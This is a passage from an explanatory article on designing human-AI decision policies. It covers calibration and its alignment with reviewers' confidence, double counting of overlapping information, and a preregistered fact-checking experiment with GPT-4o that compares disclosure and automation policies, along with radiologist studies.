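|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Bad | 40 | 4 |
| 0.4 | Mixed | 60 | 36 |
| 0.6 | Mixed | 60 | 24 |
| 0.6 | Good | 40 | 36 |

The AI is calibrated, because 40 of the 100 refunds it rated 0.4 are acceptable, as are 60 of the 100 it rated 0.6. The reviewer's impressions are also informative. The share of acceptable refunds is 10 per cent among those that look bad to her, 50 per cent among those that look mixed and 90 per cent among those that look good. But among the mixed refunds, those the AI rated 0.4 are acceptable more often than those it rated 0.6.

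This could happen if her first impression relies too heavily on the customer file, which the AI has also processed. If her impression is mixed even though the file looks poor, she has probably noticed something in the refund's favour that the AI missed, whereas a mixed impression of a customer with a good file probably means she has noticed a problem.

She gets 72 of the 80 clear cases right by following her impression. If she uses the AI's score to settle the 120 mixed cases, she blocks those rated 0.4, runs those rated 0.6 and gets only 48 right, for a total of 120 out of 200. If the designer pools the two scores, she has to guess in the mixed cases and gets about 60 right, for a total of about 132. She could reach 144 by running the mixed refunds rated 0.4 and blocking those rated 0.6, but it would be very strange to trust a refund less because the AI rates it higher.

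Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that in infinitely many decision problems, every rule that satisfies this assumption does worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is informative. A score that is right on average over all her impressions can still be wrong for each particular impression.

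She needs a score that is aligned with her own confidence. Under perfect alignment, the probability that an action is acceptable never falls when her confidence and the AI's each stay the same or rise. If violations are no larger than α, apart from a small share of cases, some sensible rule comes close to the best possible one. When a correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake 0, the gap is at most 2.5α. This bound is loose. In the refund example, the largest violation is 0.2, which would allow a gap of 0.5, but the best sensible rule gets 132 refunds right instead of 144, a gap of 0.06.

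One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's score separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence. In the example, the software would show 0.1 for refunds that look bad to her and 0.9 for those that look good. For mixed refunds, it would replace 0.4 with 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.4. She could then follow the number and get 144 right. The policies in the previous section can't do this because they use only the AI's score. Multicalibration also uses the reviewer's own impression, so she has to record it before the software shows her a number.

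There is suggestive evidence that alignment matters in practice. In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed about 15,000 predictions by 471 people in four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. In every task, people raised their confidence more when the AI's score was higher, as the theory assumes. AI advice also improved their predictions in every task, but people with that advice beat the AI alone only in recognising cities, where alignment was best. This could easily be a coincidence, since there were only four tasks and they differed in many ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution.

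Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez followed up with a controlled experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), in which 703 people played a card game for 24 rounds. Each round, the software showed the player 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, then picked a card at random from the pile. The player guessed its colour and stated her confidence, then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change her guess. Each AI probability was used with two piles. One had more red cards than the probability implied and the other had fewer by the same number, so the AI was calibrated by design.

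The experimenters controlled alignment through the 21 cards. One group saw a random sample. For a second group, the software biased the sample towards the AI's number, so if a pile had more red cards than that number implied, the sample tended to look less red than the pile. For a third group, it biased the sample away from the AI's number. The largest alignment violation was 0.06 with random samples, 0.20 with samples biased towards the AI's number and 0.10 with samples biased away from it.

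When players first guessed the less likely colour, the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than the poorly aligned group. But the groups also saw different cards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's number. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards biased towards the AI, like the poorly aligned group, but was shown a multicalibrated number, which lowered the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12. This group's final guesses improved by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

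So a bare probability can be correct on average and still mislead a reviewer in the cases where she most wants help. A designer who records reviewers' first impressions can check for this by measuring calibration separately for each kind of impression. Judging by the experiment, though, correcting the probability may bring only a modest gain.

### Double counting

Reviewers may also treat the AI's score as independent confirmation when it repeats what they already know, a mistake that psychologists and economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a reviewer reads a courier's report, decides that a refund is probably fine and then sees that the AI rates it 0.8. If the AI's rating rests mainly on the same report, it should barely raise her confidence.

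*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when this mistake outweighs the benefit of advice. In the model, a reviewer estimates an unknown quantity, such as a house price, and the loss is the squared error. She and the AI each see some of many equally informative cues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that she also sees. If the AI sees three cues and she sees two of them, λ is 2/3.

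Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H the precision of the reviewer's cues and τ_A that of the AI's. Precision is one divided by the variance, so more cues mean higher precision. The expected losses are

- reviewer alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- reviewer who sees the AI's estimate and double-counts: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The term 1/T is the loss she would have if the cues really didn't overlap, and 2λτ_A/T² is the cost of the overlap. With τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and λ = 2/3, the formulas give the following losses for a weak, a medium and a strong AI:

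| AI precision | Reviewer alone | AI alone | Reviewer with AI, double-counting | Reviewer with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

With the weak AI, the reviewer who double-counts does worse than she would alone, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. With the medium AI, she beats both her unaided estimate and the AI's, which is complementarity. With the strong AI, the AI alone has a lower loss than the reviewer who double-counts, so the designer should automate. In the last column, the reviewer knows about the overlap and corrects for it. She always does better with the AI's estimate than without it, and the designer never has reason to automate.

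When λ is below one half, most of the AI's cues are new to the reviewer and even a weak AI helps her, but above one half a weak AI hurts. Above a higher threshold, 0.75 in this example, combining the reviewer and the AI is never the best option, and the designer should use whichever is more precise alone. Improving the AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, because λ stays roughly constant if the AI draws its additional cues at random from the same pool.

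Amin and colleagues point out that the assumption behind V typically fails when human and AI information overlap like this, but they don't measure λ. In their model, λ equals the correlation between the two estimates' errors if both are equally precise, so the correlations of 0.13 and 0.20 among the fact-checkers would suggest a λ well below one half. The comparison is rough because the fact-checkers were judging statements true or false. An employee who reads exactly the same customer file as the AI could have a much higher λ.

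A bare 0.8 doesn't help her with this problem, because she can't see which facts it is based on. Amin and colleagues recommend training the AI to predict what people miss, and suggest that interfaces could separate new information from information the person already has. In the shop, the screen might show that the score uses the courier's report but not the record of phone calls. A reviewer who remembers a call would then know that she has something to add.

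### Showing facts instead of a score

A designer could go further and replace the score with a few facts about the case. Guo and Spiess study this approach. The reviewer can verify a fact, unlike a probability, and if she already knew it, she can see that she has learned nothing new. Even if a language model chooses the facts, it can't misstate them if the software copies them directly from the record.

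But the choice of which fact to show also carries information. Suppose the software can show one of two facts about a refund: whether the courier reported a problem, or whether the customer has a clean history. It shows the courier's report when both facts count in the refund's favour or both count against it, and the customer's history when they conflict. A sophisticated reviewer, who knows this rule, can work out both facts from the one she sees, while a naive reviewer, who doesn't think about why she was shown that fact, learns only one.

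Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and vice versa. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even if the software shows just one yes-or-no fact, so no known algorithm can solve all large instances quickly. For naive readers, the software can compare the possible selections of facts for each case and pick the best, which is feasible if it shows only a few. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

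In their housing simulation, a reader who sees no facts about a home has a loss of 1. A naive reader who saw the same ten features for every home had a loss of 0.385, and one who saw ten features chosen for each home had a loss of 0.160. Choosing features for each home worked better, but the selection rule could use the home's actual market value to pick features that moved the reader's estimate towards that value. The shop doesn't know in advance which refunds are acceptable, so its software could at best pick facts that move reviewers towards the AI's own assessment, even when that assessment is wrong.

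The theory of V also doesn't cover highlighting. Two facts may imply the same probability of an acceptable refund but combine very differently with what a reviewer knows, so a curve measured with bare scores can't be used to predict how well she will do with facts. Guo and Spiess have a partial answer for sophisticated readers. When the aim is to give the reader an accurate picture of the case, the rule that is best if she has no private information also has the best worst-case performance if the designer doesn't know what private information she has. The proof doesn't apply to naive readers, so a shop that wants to show facts would have to test how its own reviewers respond to them.

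## The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a designer can use V to predict how well a policy will work before trying it. In July 2024 (Stage 1), they showed reviewers the exact AI assessment of every case and estimated V from the reviewers' decisions. They then used V to find the best policies and predict their accuracy. In September (Stage 2), they tried five policies on new reviewers.

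Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) registered the design and planned tests for the experiment in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* before Stage 1. In an amendment dated 20 August, they recorded the cut-offs for all five policies so that they could not fit the policies to the Stage 2 results.

### The task

The reviewers in Stage 1 were 1,501 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They roughly matched the US adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each judged 30 statements after five practice ones. The screen showed the statement, the AI assessment, a link to a Google search on the subject and a slider. Reviewers could look up anything before setting the slider to their probability that the statement was true. Anything above 0.5 counted as calling it true, which corresponds to running an action in the shop.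 After each statement, they saw the correct answer.

Reviewers earned 35 cents for every statement they classified correctly. They could also win $20 in a lottery, with better odds the closer their stated probabilities came to the truth. Under these two payments, reviewers did best by reporting the probability they believed. Before starting, they learned what share of the statements was true and that the AI was calibrated, then answered questions that checked their understanding.

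The statements came from *FEVEROUS*, a public dataset by Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021). Annotators wrote statements based on Wikipedia text and tables, and other annotators decided whether Wikipedia supported or refuted them. From about 79,000 statements, Agarwal and colleagues removed those without enough evidence, some 33,500 with possible language errors, and a few hundred others, mostly statements whose truth can change, such as those about a person's age. This left 41,969 statements, of which 65.4 per cent were true.

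The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability that its answer would start with each word. If "true" had a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.20, the raw score was 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. They then sorted the statements into 200 groups by raw score and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group. Anyone who followed these calibrated assessments on every statement would be right 73.3 per cent of the time.

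### Reviewers' accuracy at each assessment

Stage 1 produced 45,030 judgments. To estimate V(0.5), for example, Agarwal and colleagues took the judgments of statements with assessments near 0.5 and fitted a straight line through the shares of correct answers, giving the most weight to the statements nearest 0.5. The line's height at 0.5 is the estimate. They repeated this along the whole scale to get a curve without assuming its overall shape.

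Reviewers were right 73.5 per cent of the time overall, almost exactly as often as the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others:

| Disclosed probability | Reviewers correct (%) | AI alone correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73 | 76 |
| 0.50 | 62 | 50 |
| 0.57 | 64 | 57 |
| 0.65 | 67 | 65 |
| 0.81 | 79 | 81 |

The AI was more accurate than reviewers when its assessment was below 0.33 or above 0.69. A reviewer could have earned more on these statements by copying the AI's assessment. Moehring said in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that reviewers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95 per cent chance that a statement was true. Reviewers gave the AI's assessment too little weight, mainly because they were too confident in their own findings.

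The estimated V was approximately convex. A statistical test found no evidence against convexity (p = 0.96), although this doesn't prove that V is convex. When planning the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues expected standard errors of up to two percentage points at individual assessments, so they could have missed a small hump. But pooling the assessments under such a hump would raise accuracy by at most the hump's height, and only for those statements. Full disclosure of the delegated cases was therefore the obvious choice for a designer.

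### Five policies

In Stage 2, 2,000 new reviewers each judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order. They learned that they would get help from a different AI fact-checker in each block of eight. The policies were:

- Full disclosure with automation. The software decides statements rated below 0.33 or above 0.69. Reviewers decide the rest and see the exact assessment.
- No disclosure with automation. The software decides statements rated below 0.40 or above 0.67. Reviewers decide the rest and learn only that 57 per cent of them are true.
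- Full disclosure without automation. Reviewers decide every statement and see the exact assessment, as in Stage 1.
- Stoplight without automation. Reviewers decide every statement but see only one of three numbers. The number is 0.24 for assessments up to 0.39, 0.57 for those from 0.40 to 0.67, and 0.81 for those from 0.68.
- No disclosure without automation. Reviewers decide every statement and learn only that 65 per cent are true.

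The software decides slightly more cases itself when it hides the assessments. A reviewer who sees that a statement is rated 0.35 takes this into account and is about as accurate as the AI, but one who knows only that 57 per cent of her statements are true is likely to accept that statement too readily. Adding low-rated statements to her pile also moves its average towards 0.5, where V is lower.

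Agarwal and colleagues had planned only four policies and added the stoplight after Stage 1. Because full disclosure was optimal, testing the best policy without automation would mostly have repeated Stage 1. The stoplight was a harder test because it pooled many assessments that reviewers had previously seen separately. It is named after the red, yellow and green labels that such a system could use. Some risk assessment tools that courts use before trial also report only a few levels. The reviewers saw numbers, however, so the experiment didn't test whether colours would work as well.

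The table compares predicted and measured accuracy, in per cent. The second column of predictions uses a new estimate of V from the Stage 2 reviewers who had full disclosure without automation.

| Policy | Predicted with V from Stage 1 | Predicted with V from Stage 2 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure with automation | 75.1 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| No disclosure with automation | 74.8 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
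| Full disclosure without automation | 73.5 | – | 72.3 |
| Stoplight without automation | 73.2 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| No disclosure without automation | 67.3 | 66.9 | 68.9 |

As predicted, full disclosure with automation performed best, beating full automation (73.3 per cent) by 1.6 percentage points and full disclosure without automation by 2.6 points. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, but its 0.2-point lead over no disclosure with automation could be. There was also no clear difference between the stoplight and full disclosure when reviewers decided every case. The stoplight led by 2.2 points in a comparison that used only each reviewer's first policy, but that estimate is noisy and the lead may be due to chance.

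All the Stage 1 predictions were within 1.6 points of the results, but close agreement was easier to achieve for the two policies with automation. Under these policies, reviewers judged only the delegated statements. For the automated ones, Agarwal and colleagues used the accuracy implied by the AI's calibrated assessments in both the prediction and the result. With full disclosure, the software decided more than half of the statements, so a two-point error in predicting reviewers' accuracy would have caused an error of less than one point in predicting overall accuracy.

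The policies without automation are a stricter test, and the Stage 1 predictions did less well on them. In a joint test of all the Stage 1 predictions, the differences from the results were larger than chance would normally produce (p = 0.01). Part of the reason is that, with full disclosure, the Stage 2 reviewers were 1.2 points less accurate than the Stage 1 reviewers. They also worked a little faster, perhaps because they had more statements to judge. With V from Stage 2, which removes this difference between the groups, the predictions pass the joint test (p = 0.17). A shop that estimates V once and relies on it for years should expect some drift, since even two groups from the same website, two months apart, differed by about a point.

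Agarwal and colleagues also considered two ways to improve on their five policies. The first was to ask reviewers for their own probabilities and use a statistical model to combine these with the AI assessments. The best such model they could fit was right 75.3 per cent of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best policy. The second was to tailor the policies to different reviewers. Reviewers who did well on the comprehension questions were predicted to be more accurate, but giving each group its own cut-offs raised predicted accuracy by at most half a percentage point, whether reviewers were grouped by comprehension, performance, effort or overconfidence.

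### Why automation made disclosure almost worthless

Without automation, full disclosure raised accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent. With automation, it raised accuracy from 74.7 to 74.9 per cent. The three groups of the stoplight policy help to explain the difference, because Agarwal and colleagues report how accurate reviewers were on similar statements when they knew only that 65 per cent of all statements were true:

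| AI assessment | Average | Correct without the assessment (%) | Correct with the stoplight number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.39 | 0.24 | 61 | 73 |
| 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.57 | 64 | about 64 |
| 0.68 to 1 | 0.81 | 74 | 78 |

The stoplight number improved reviewers' results by 12 points on statements that the AI considered probably false. Reviewers who don't see the number start by assuming that a statement is more likely true than false, and miss many of the false ones. The gain was 4 points on statements that the AI considered probably true, and there was no gain on those in between. The reported averages imply that about 13 per cent of the statements were in the probably false group, 33 per cent in the middle group and 53 per cent in the probably true group. Weighted by group size, the gains add up to a little under 4 points overall, close to the measured gain of 3.6.

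With automation, the AI decides the statements in the two outer groups. It is right 76 per cent of the time in the first group and 81 per cent in the third, which is more accurate than reviewers who see the number. Reviewers decide only the middle group, where they are right about 64 per cent of the time whether or not they see the number.

Pooling the assessments in the middle group, so that reviewers can't tell a 0.42 from a 0.66, lowers their accuracy by less than half a point, because V is almost a straight line in that range. Reviewers are right 62 per cent of the time at 0.50, 64 per cent at 0.57 and 67 per cent at 0.65. On a straight line between the first and last of these points, accuracy at 0.57 would be 64.3 per cent.

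Under a policy that hides the AI's assessments from reviewers, the AI still decides the clear cases and picks the ones reviewers should see. In this experiment, those two tasks accounted for nearly all of its benefit. A designer who can let the AI decide some cases could therefore hide the score from reviewers and lose almost nothing, while a designer who must have a person decide every case should show it, at least in three levels.

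### The prediction that failed

The largest prediction error was for the policy with neither disclosure nor automation, where V from Stage 1 gave a predicted accuracy of 67.3 per cent and reviewers achieved 68.9. The prediction was based on reviewers' accuracy on statements that the AI had rated about 0.65, the average rating across all statements. It would have been right if people found a mixture of statements rated from 0 to 1 exactly as hard as statements all rated 0.65.

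The most likely explanation is that statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. The accuracy of reviewers who couldn't see the assessments supports this. If their findings were conditionally independent of the AI assessment, their accuracy would change linearly with that assessment. A straight line through their accuracies of 64 and 74 per cent in the two higher groups predicts about 50 per cent for the lowest group. They were right 61 per cent of the time in that group, so they were unusually good at spotting the falsehoods that the AI also spotted.

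The theory of V rules out this overlap in information, but the overlap had only a small effect on the total. If reviewers had already known everything the AI knew, Agarwal and colleagues would have measured about 73.5 per cent, as with full disclosure. The actual figure was much closer to the prediction based on V.

But even a small error in predicted accuracy can mean a large error in the predicted value of disclosure. When reviewers decided everything, full disclosure added 3.5 points, but the predicted gain was 6.2 points using V from Stage 1 and 5.5 using V from Stage 2. With either prediction, a designer deciding whether to build disclosure would have expected over one and a half times the actual benefit. The designer would still have chosen correctly between the two policies, because reviewers were clearly more accurate with the assessments than without them.

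### Comparison with triage

Algorithmic triage usually treats a person's accuracy on a given case as fixed. On that assumption, reviewers under the stoplight policy would be as accurate when they see the three numbers as they are when the assessments are hidden, which gives 61, 64 and 74 per cent for the three groups. The first prediction is 12 points too low and the third is 4 points too low. V from Stage 1 predicted 73, 64 and 79 per cent, and none of these differs significantly from the results.

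The comparison is a little unfair to triage, whose methods are meant to decide who gets a case, not to predict the effect of a message. A fairer comparison would involve only routing. Agarwal and colleagues calculate what would happen if the software accepted every statement rated above 0.58 and sent the rest to reviewers without its assessments. Reviewers would then know that their pile contained fewer true statements than usual, and V predicts that they would decide 65.3 per cent of it correctly. Triage predicts 61.2 per cent because it ignores this change in their beliefs.

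Nobody has tested that policy, so it's unclear which prediction is closer. The policy that combines automation with no disclosure doesn't show which method predicts better either. It removes statements from both ends of the scale, so the share of true ones falls only from 65 to 57 per cent, and both methods predict that reviewers will be right 64 per cent of the time. The evidence that V predicts better than triage therefore comes from messages that changed reviewers' beliefs considerably. A direct test would be most useful to a designer who automates only approvals or only refusals.

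### How far the results carry over

The reviewers were members of the public who earned a few cents for each correct answer, and professionals may respond differently. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that showing AI predictions to radiologists did not improve their performance on average. Moehring told Krass that the radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. A designer would delegate the uncertain cases to humans, so showing the AI's assessment of those cases could do harm in a hospital, even though it made almost no difference to the fact-checkers.

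The fact-checkers also saw the correct answer a few seconds after each decision. An employee who approves a refund may never find out whether she was right, so she has less chance to learn how much to trust the AI or her own judgment. This difference may not matter much, because the fact-checkers' accuracy changed little as they worked through their statements.

The set-up probably also contributed to the human advantage on uncertain statements. Reviewers could search Google for statements that came from Wikipedia, while GPT-4o had to rely on its training. An AI agent in a shop, by contrast, can often open the same files as the employee who checks it, though the employee may know things that are not in any file.

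The statements were politically neutral, and reviewers had no reason to want one answer more than the other. They also had little reason to fear one kind of mistake more than the other, because accepting a falsehood had the same consequences for them as rejecting a truth. For example, if 65 of 100 statements are true, two reviewers could each judge 74 correctly, but one might accept 20 falsehoods and reject 6 truths while the other accepts 6 falsehoods and rejects 20 truths. If each accepted falsehood counts as 9 points and each rejected truth as 1, the first reviewer's mistakes total 186 points and the second's total 74. The experiment's accuracy measure would be the same for both, so a designer who worries about harmful actions can't reuse its cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69.

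Some of the answers that counted as correct were wrong or doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 statements, disagreed with the label on three, and couldn't find enough information to decide on another three. The annotators had also disagreed with each other fairly often. Aly and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 for the labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two annotators relied on the same evidence, kappa was 0.92, so most disagreements came from finding different evidence rather than interpreting it differently.

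Random errors in the labels make both the reviewers and the AI look less accurate. If 6 per cent of the labels are wrong, a reviewer who is actually right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.06 = 76.4 per cent. The AI's measured accuracy falls in the same way, so the ranking of the policies is probably reliable. It would be less reliable if the wrong labels were concentrated among the statements on which the AI was uncertain.

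Independent researchers can't easily check any of this. When Agarwal and colleagues last updated their entry in the trial registry, in June 2025, it listed no public data.

### Predictions for a stronger AI

For the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, replaced GPT-4o, which was by then more than two years old. They asked Sol, with and without web search, for the probability that each of 5,000 randomly chosen statements was true, and calibrated its answers. They then combined these assessments with V from Stage 1. No new reviewers took part, so the results for policies that involve people are predictions based on how people behaved in July 2024.

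| AI | AI decides everything (%) | Reviewers decide everything, full disclosure (%) | Best policy (%) | Share delegated under best policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 13.9 |

The predictions for GPT-4o differ slightly from those given earlier because they cover only the 5,000 statements.

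Letting reviewers decide everything was predicted to be slightly better than letting the AI decide everything with GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse with Sol and web search. If people keep under-responding as they did in 2024, requiring a human to make every decision will sacrifice more performance as the AI improves.

With Sol, the best policy still delegates about one statement in seven to reviewers, but it gains only 0.4 points over full automation before rounding. Most of the delegated statements are near the edges of the range from 0.33 to 0.69, where reviewers are barely more accurate than the AI. The designer would need about 35 reviews to get one extra correct decision, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o. If reviews cost anything, an organization with such an AI might do better to stop reviewing this kind of case.

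These predictions need a stronger assumption than the ones Agarwal and colleagues tested in Stage 2. V must stay the same when the AI changes, as well as when the policy does. A statement that Sol rates 0.5 must be as easy for people to judge as one that GPT-4o rated 0.5. This seems doubtful. GPT-4o may have been unsure because it couldn't remember a fact that a reviewer could find on Wikipedia in a minute. If Sol is still unsure after searching the web, the evidence is probably obscure or ambiguous, and a reviewer with a search engine may do no better. In that case, even the predicted gain of 0.4 points is too optimistic. Reviewers may also have changed since 2024. If they have learned to follow confident AI systems more closely, the loss from letting them decide everything would be less than 3.4 points.

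Faulty labels also matter more for a stronger AI. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the label, and judged the label wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that sample is typical, only 5 or 6 per cent of Sol's answers are clear mistakes, compared with the 13.6 per cent that the table implies. Some of the statements on which Sol appears uncertain may have unreliable labels, and sending those to reviewers achieves nothing. Sol also often seems to have rounded its probabilities, which makes them less informative. With web access, it could in principle have found the dataset, though its many disagreements with the labels suggest that it mostly didn't.

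An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that people can still improve the results of an AI with about this accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI with a search engine judged whether each sentence was accurate and was right 87.7 per cent of the time. The researchers ran this AI 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often its valid answers agreed. They gave people the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, about 15 per cent of the total. On these, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using people's judgments for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, a gain of 1.6 points and about four times the gain predicted for Sol.

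A designer should expect a smaller gain than this, for two reasons. First, the figure for people is a majority vote among five or six raters on average. On the full set of sentences, such votes were right 80.6 per cent of the time, against 75.1 per cent for individual raters. Second, Jain and colleagues picked the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences. Still, people's advantage of almost 11 points on the delegated sentences is large enough that Sol's predicted gain could be too low.

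Jain and colleagues found that what raters saw mattered even after automation. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when raters could see search results and quotations that the AI had selected, but not its verdict. Displays that added the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence led raters to rely on the AI too much, whereas the fact-checkers on Prolific had relied too little on a bare probability. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

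## Reviewers who misjudge the assessment, and coarser signals as a remedy

The fact-checkers gave the AI's assessment too little weight compared with their own findings. People can do this because they trust the AI too little or because they trust their own research too much. A designer who knows V doesn't need to know which reason applies, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the mistake, for example by training reviewers.

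### Two reasons for under-response

Grether's model of biased updating is easier to use with logarithms. Let logit(p) stand for log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Let x be the AI assessment and s the probability that the reviewer's own information would justify by itself. If half of all actions are acceptable and the two sources are conditionally independent, a Bayesian simply adds logit(x) and logit(s). A reviewer who gives them the wrong weights ends up with a probability p, where

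logit(p) = b × logit(x) + c × logit(s).

If the share of acceptable actions isn't one half, x and s both include this base rate, so a Bayesian has to subtract it once. For a Bayesian, b and c are both 1. Agarwal and colleagues use "AI neglect" for responding too little to the AI assessment and "overconfidence" for responding too strongly to one's own information. They estimated that fact-checkers put weights of about 0.8 on the AI assessment and 1.6 on their own information. For radiologists, the weights were 0.26 and 0.87.

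The table applies these weights to an action the AI rates 0.8. The last column gives the AI assessment a reviewer needs before she runs an action that her own check puts at 0.3.

| Weights | AI (b) | Own information (c) | Final probability if own check says 0.3 | Final probability if own check says 0.7 | AI assessment needed to outweigh 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
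| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

With either set of estimated weights, a reviewer whose check gives 0.3 blocks an action that she should allow. The fact-checkers' weights lead to this mistake mainly because they give too much weight to the bad result, and the radiologists' because they give almost none to the AI's 0.8. When the check and the AI agree, a reviewer with the fact-checkers' weights is slightly too confident, and one with the radiologists' weights is not confident enough.

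Agarwal and colleagues used a more flexible method than this formula to estimate how much each bias worsened the fact-checkers' judgements. They started with reviewers who couldn't see the AI's assessments and whose stated probabilities reflected only their own information. If 75 per cent of the statements that these reviewers rated 0.9 were true, for example, then the information behind a rating of 0.9 justified a probability of 0.75. This gave a distribution of how strong reviewers' own evidence was. Among reviewers who saw an assessment of, say, 0.8, the researchers assumed that those with stronger evidence for a statement gave it a higher probability. They could then match the ranking of stated probabilities to the ranking of evidence, work out which probability people stated for each combination of own evidence and AI assessment, and compare it with the Bayesian answer.

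Correcting only the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting only the neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. A fully Bayesian reviewer would have gained 2.2 points. The weights in the table show why the two corrections differ. If c fell from 1.6 to 1, the AI assessment needed to outweigh a reviewer's own assessment of 0.3 would fall from 0.84 to 0.74. If b rose from 0.8 to 1 instead, it would fall only to 0.80.

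The reviewers' stated probabilities also suggest overconfidence. Twenty-nine per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16 per cent of those they called definitely true were false. The errors were especially large among those who hadn't consulted any outside source.

The split between 1.7 and 0.1 is less certain than the accuracy results. It was not part of the registered plan, and it assumes that all reviewers combine evidence in the same way. It also assumes that the time they took, their clicks on the search link and their reports of using other sources capture every change in effort. Still, the two numbers are far enough apart that moderate errors would probably not change which is larger.

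### The radiologists

The evidence that radiologists gave the AI low weight comes from an experiment with 227 professionals who examined chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and the rest were staff at a hospital group in Vietnam. Agarwal and colleagues independently varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for each disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays but used only the image.

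To compare a radiologist's judgments with and without the AI, the researchers needed her to read the same X-ray more than once, and she might remember it. They therefore ran three versions of the experiment:

- Each radiologist read 60 cases once, 15 under each of the four combinations of AI and history.
- Each radiologist read 60 cases under all four combinations, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
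- Each radiologist read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

In the second version, radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so the breaks seem to have worked.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital. They assessed every case, and their average probability determined which answer counted as correct.

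The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but surprisingly, they gained nothing on average from seeing its predictions, even though they moved their probabilities towards them. The AI helped only when it was confident. Its effect also depended on the radiologists' own confidence, helping when they were unsure and doing harm when they were confident. Clinical history did improve their diagnoses, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

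Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why it sometimes did harm. If a radiologist counts the AI's evidence at half its value and still changes her diagnosis, the full value would have changed it too, so a Bayesian would have made the same change. Under-weighting makes her miss some useful changes but doesn't lead to bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists also made the double-counting mistake described earlier, which could happen when the AI and the radiologist react to the same shadow on the X-ray.

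Given these mistakes, the best policy sends most patients to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, the best policy would show them the prediction for many more patients.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that radiologists and fact-checkers make such different mistakes because professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also differed in task, AI and estimation method. The radiologists also reported little distrust of the AI, with only 16 per cent saying in a survey at the end that they thought it was inaccurate.

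### How human-AI pairs usually compare with the better partner

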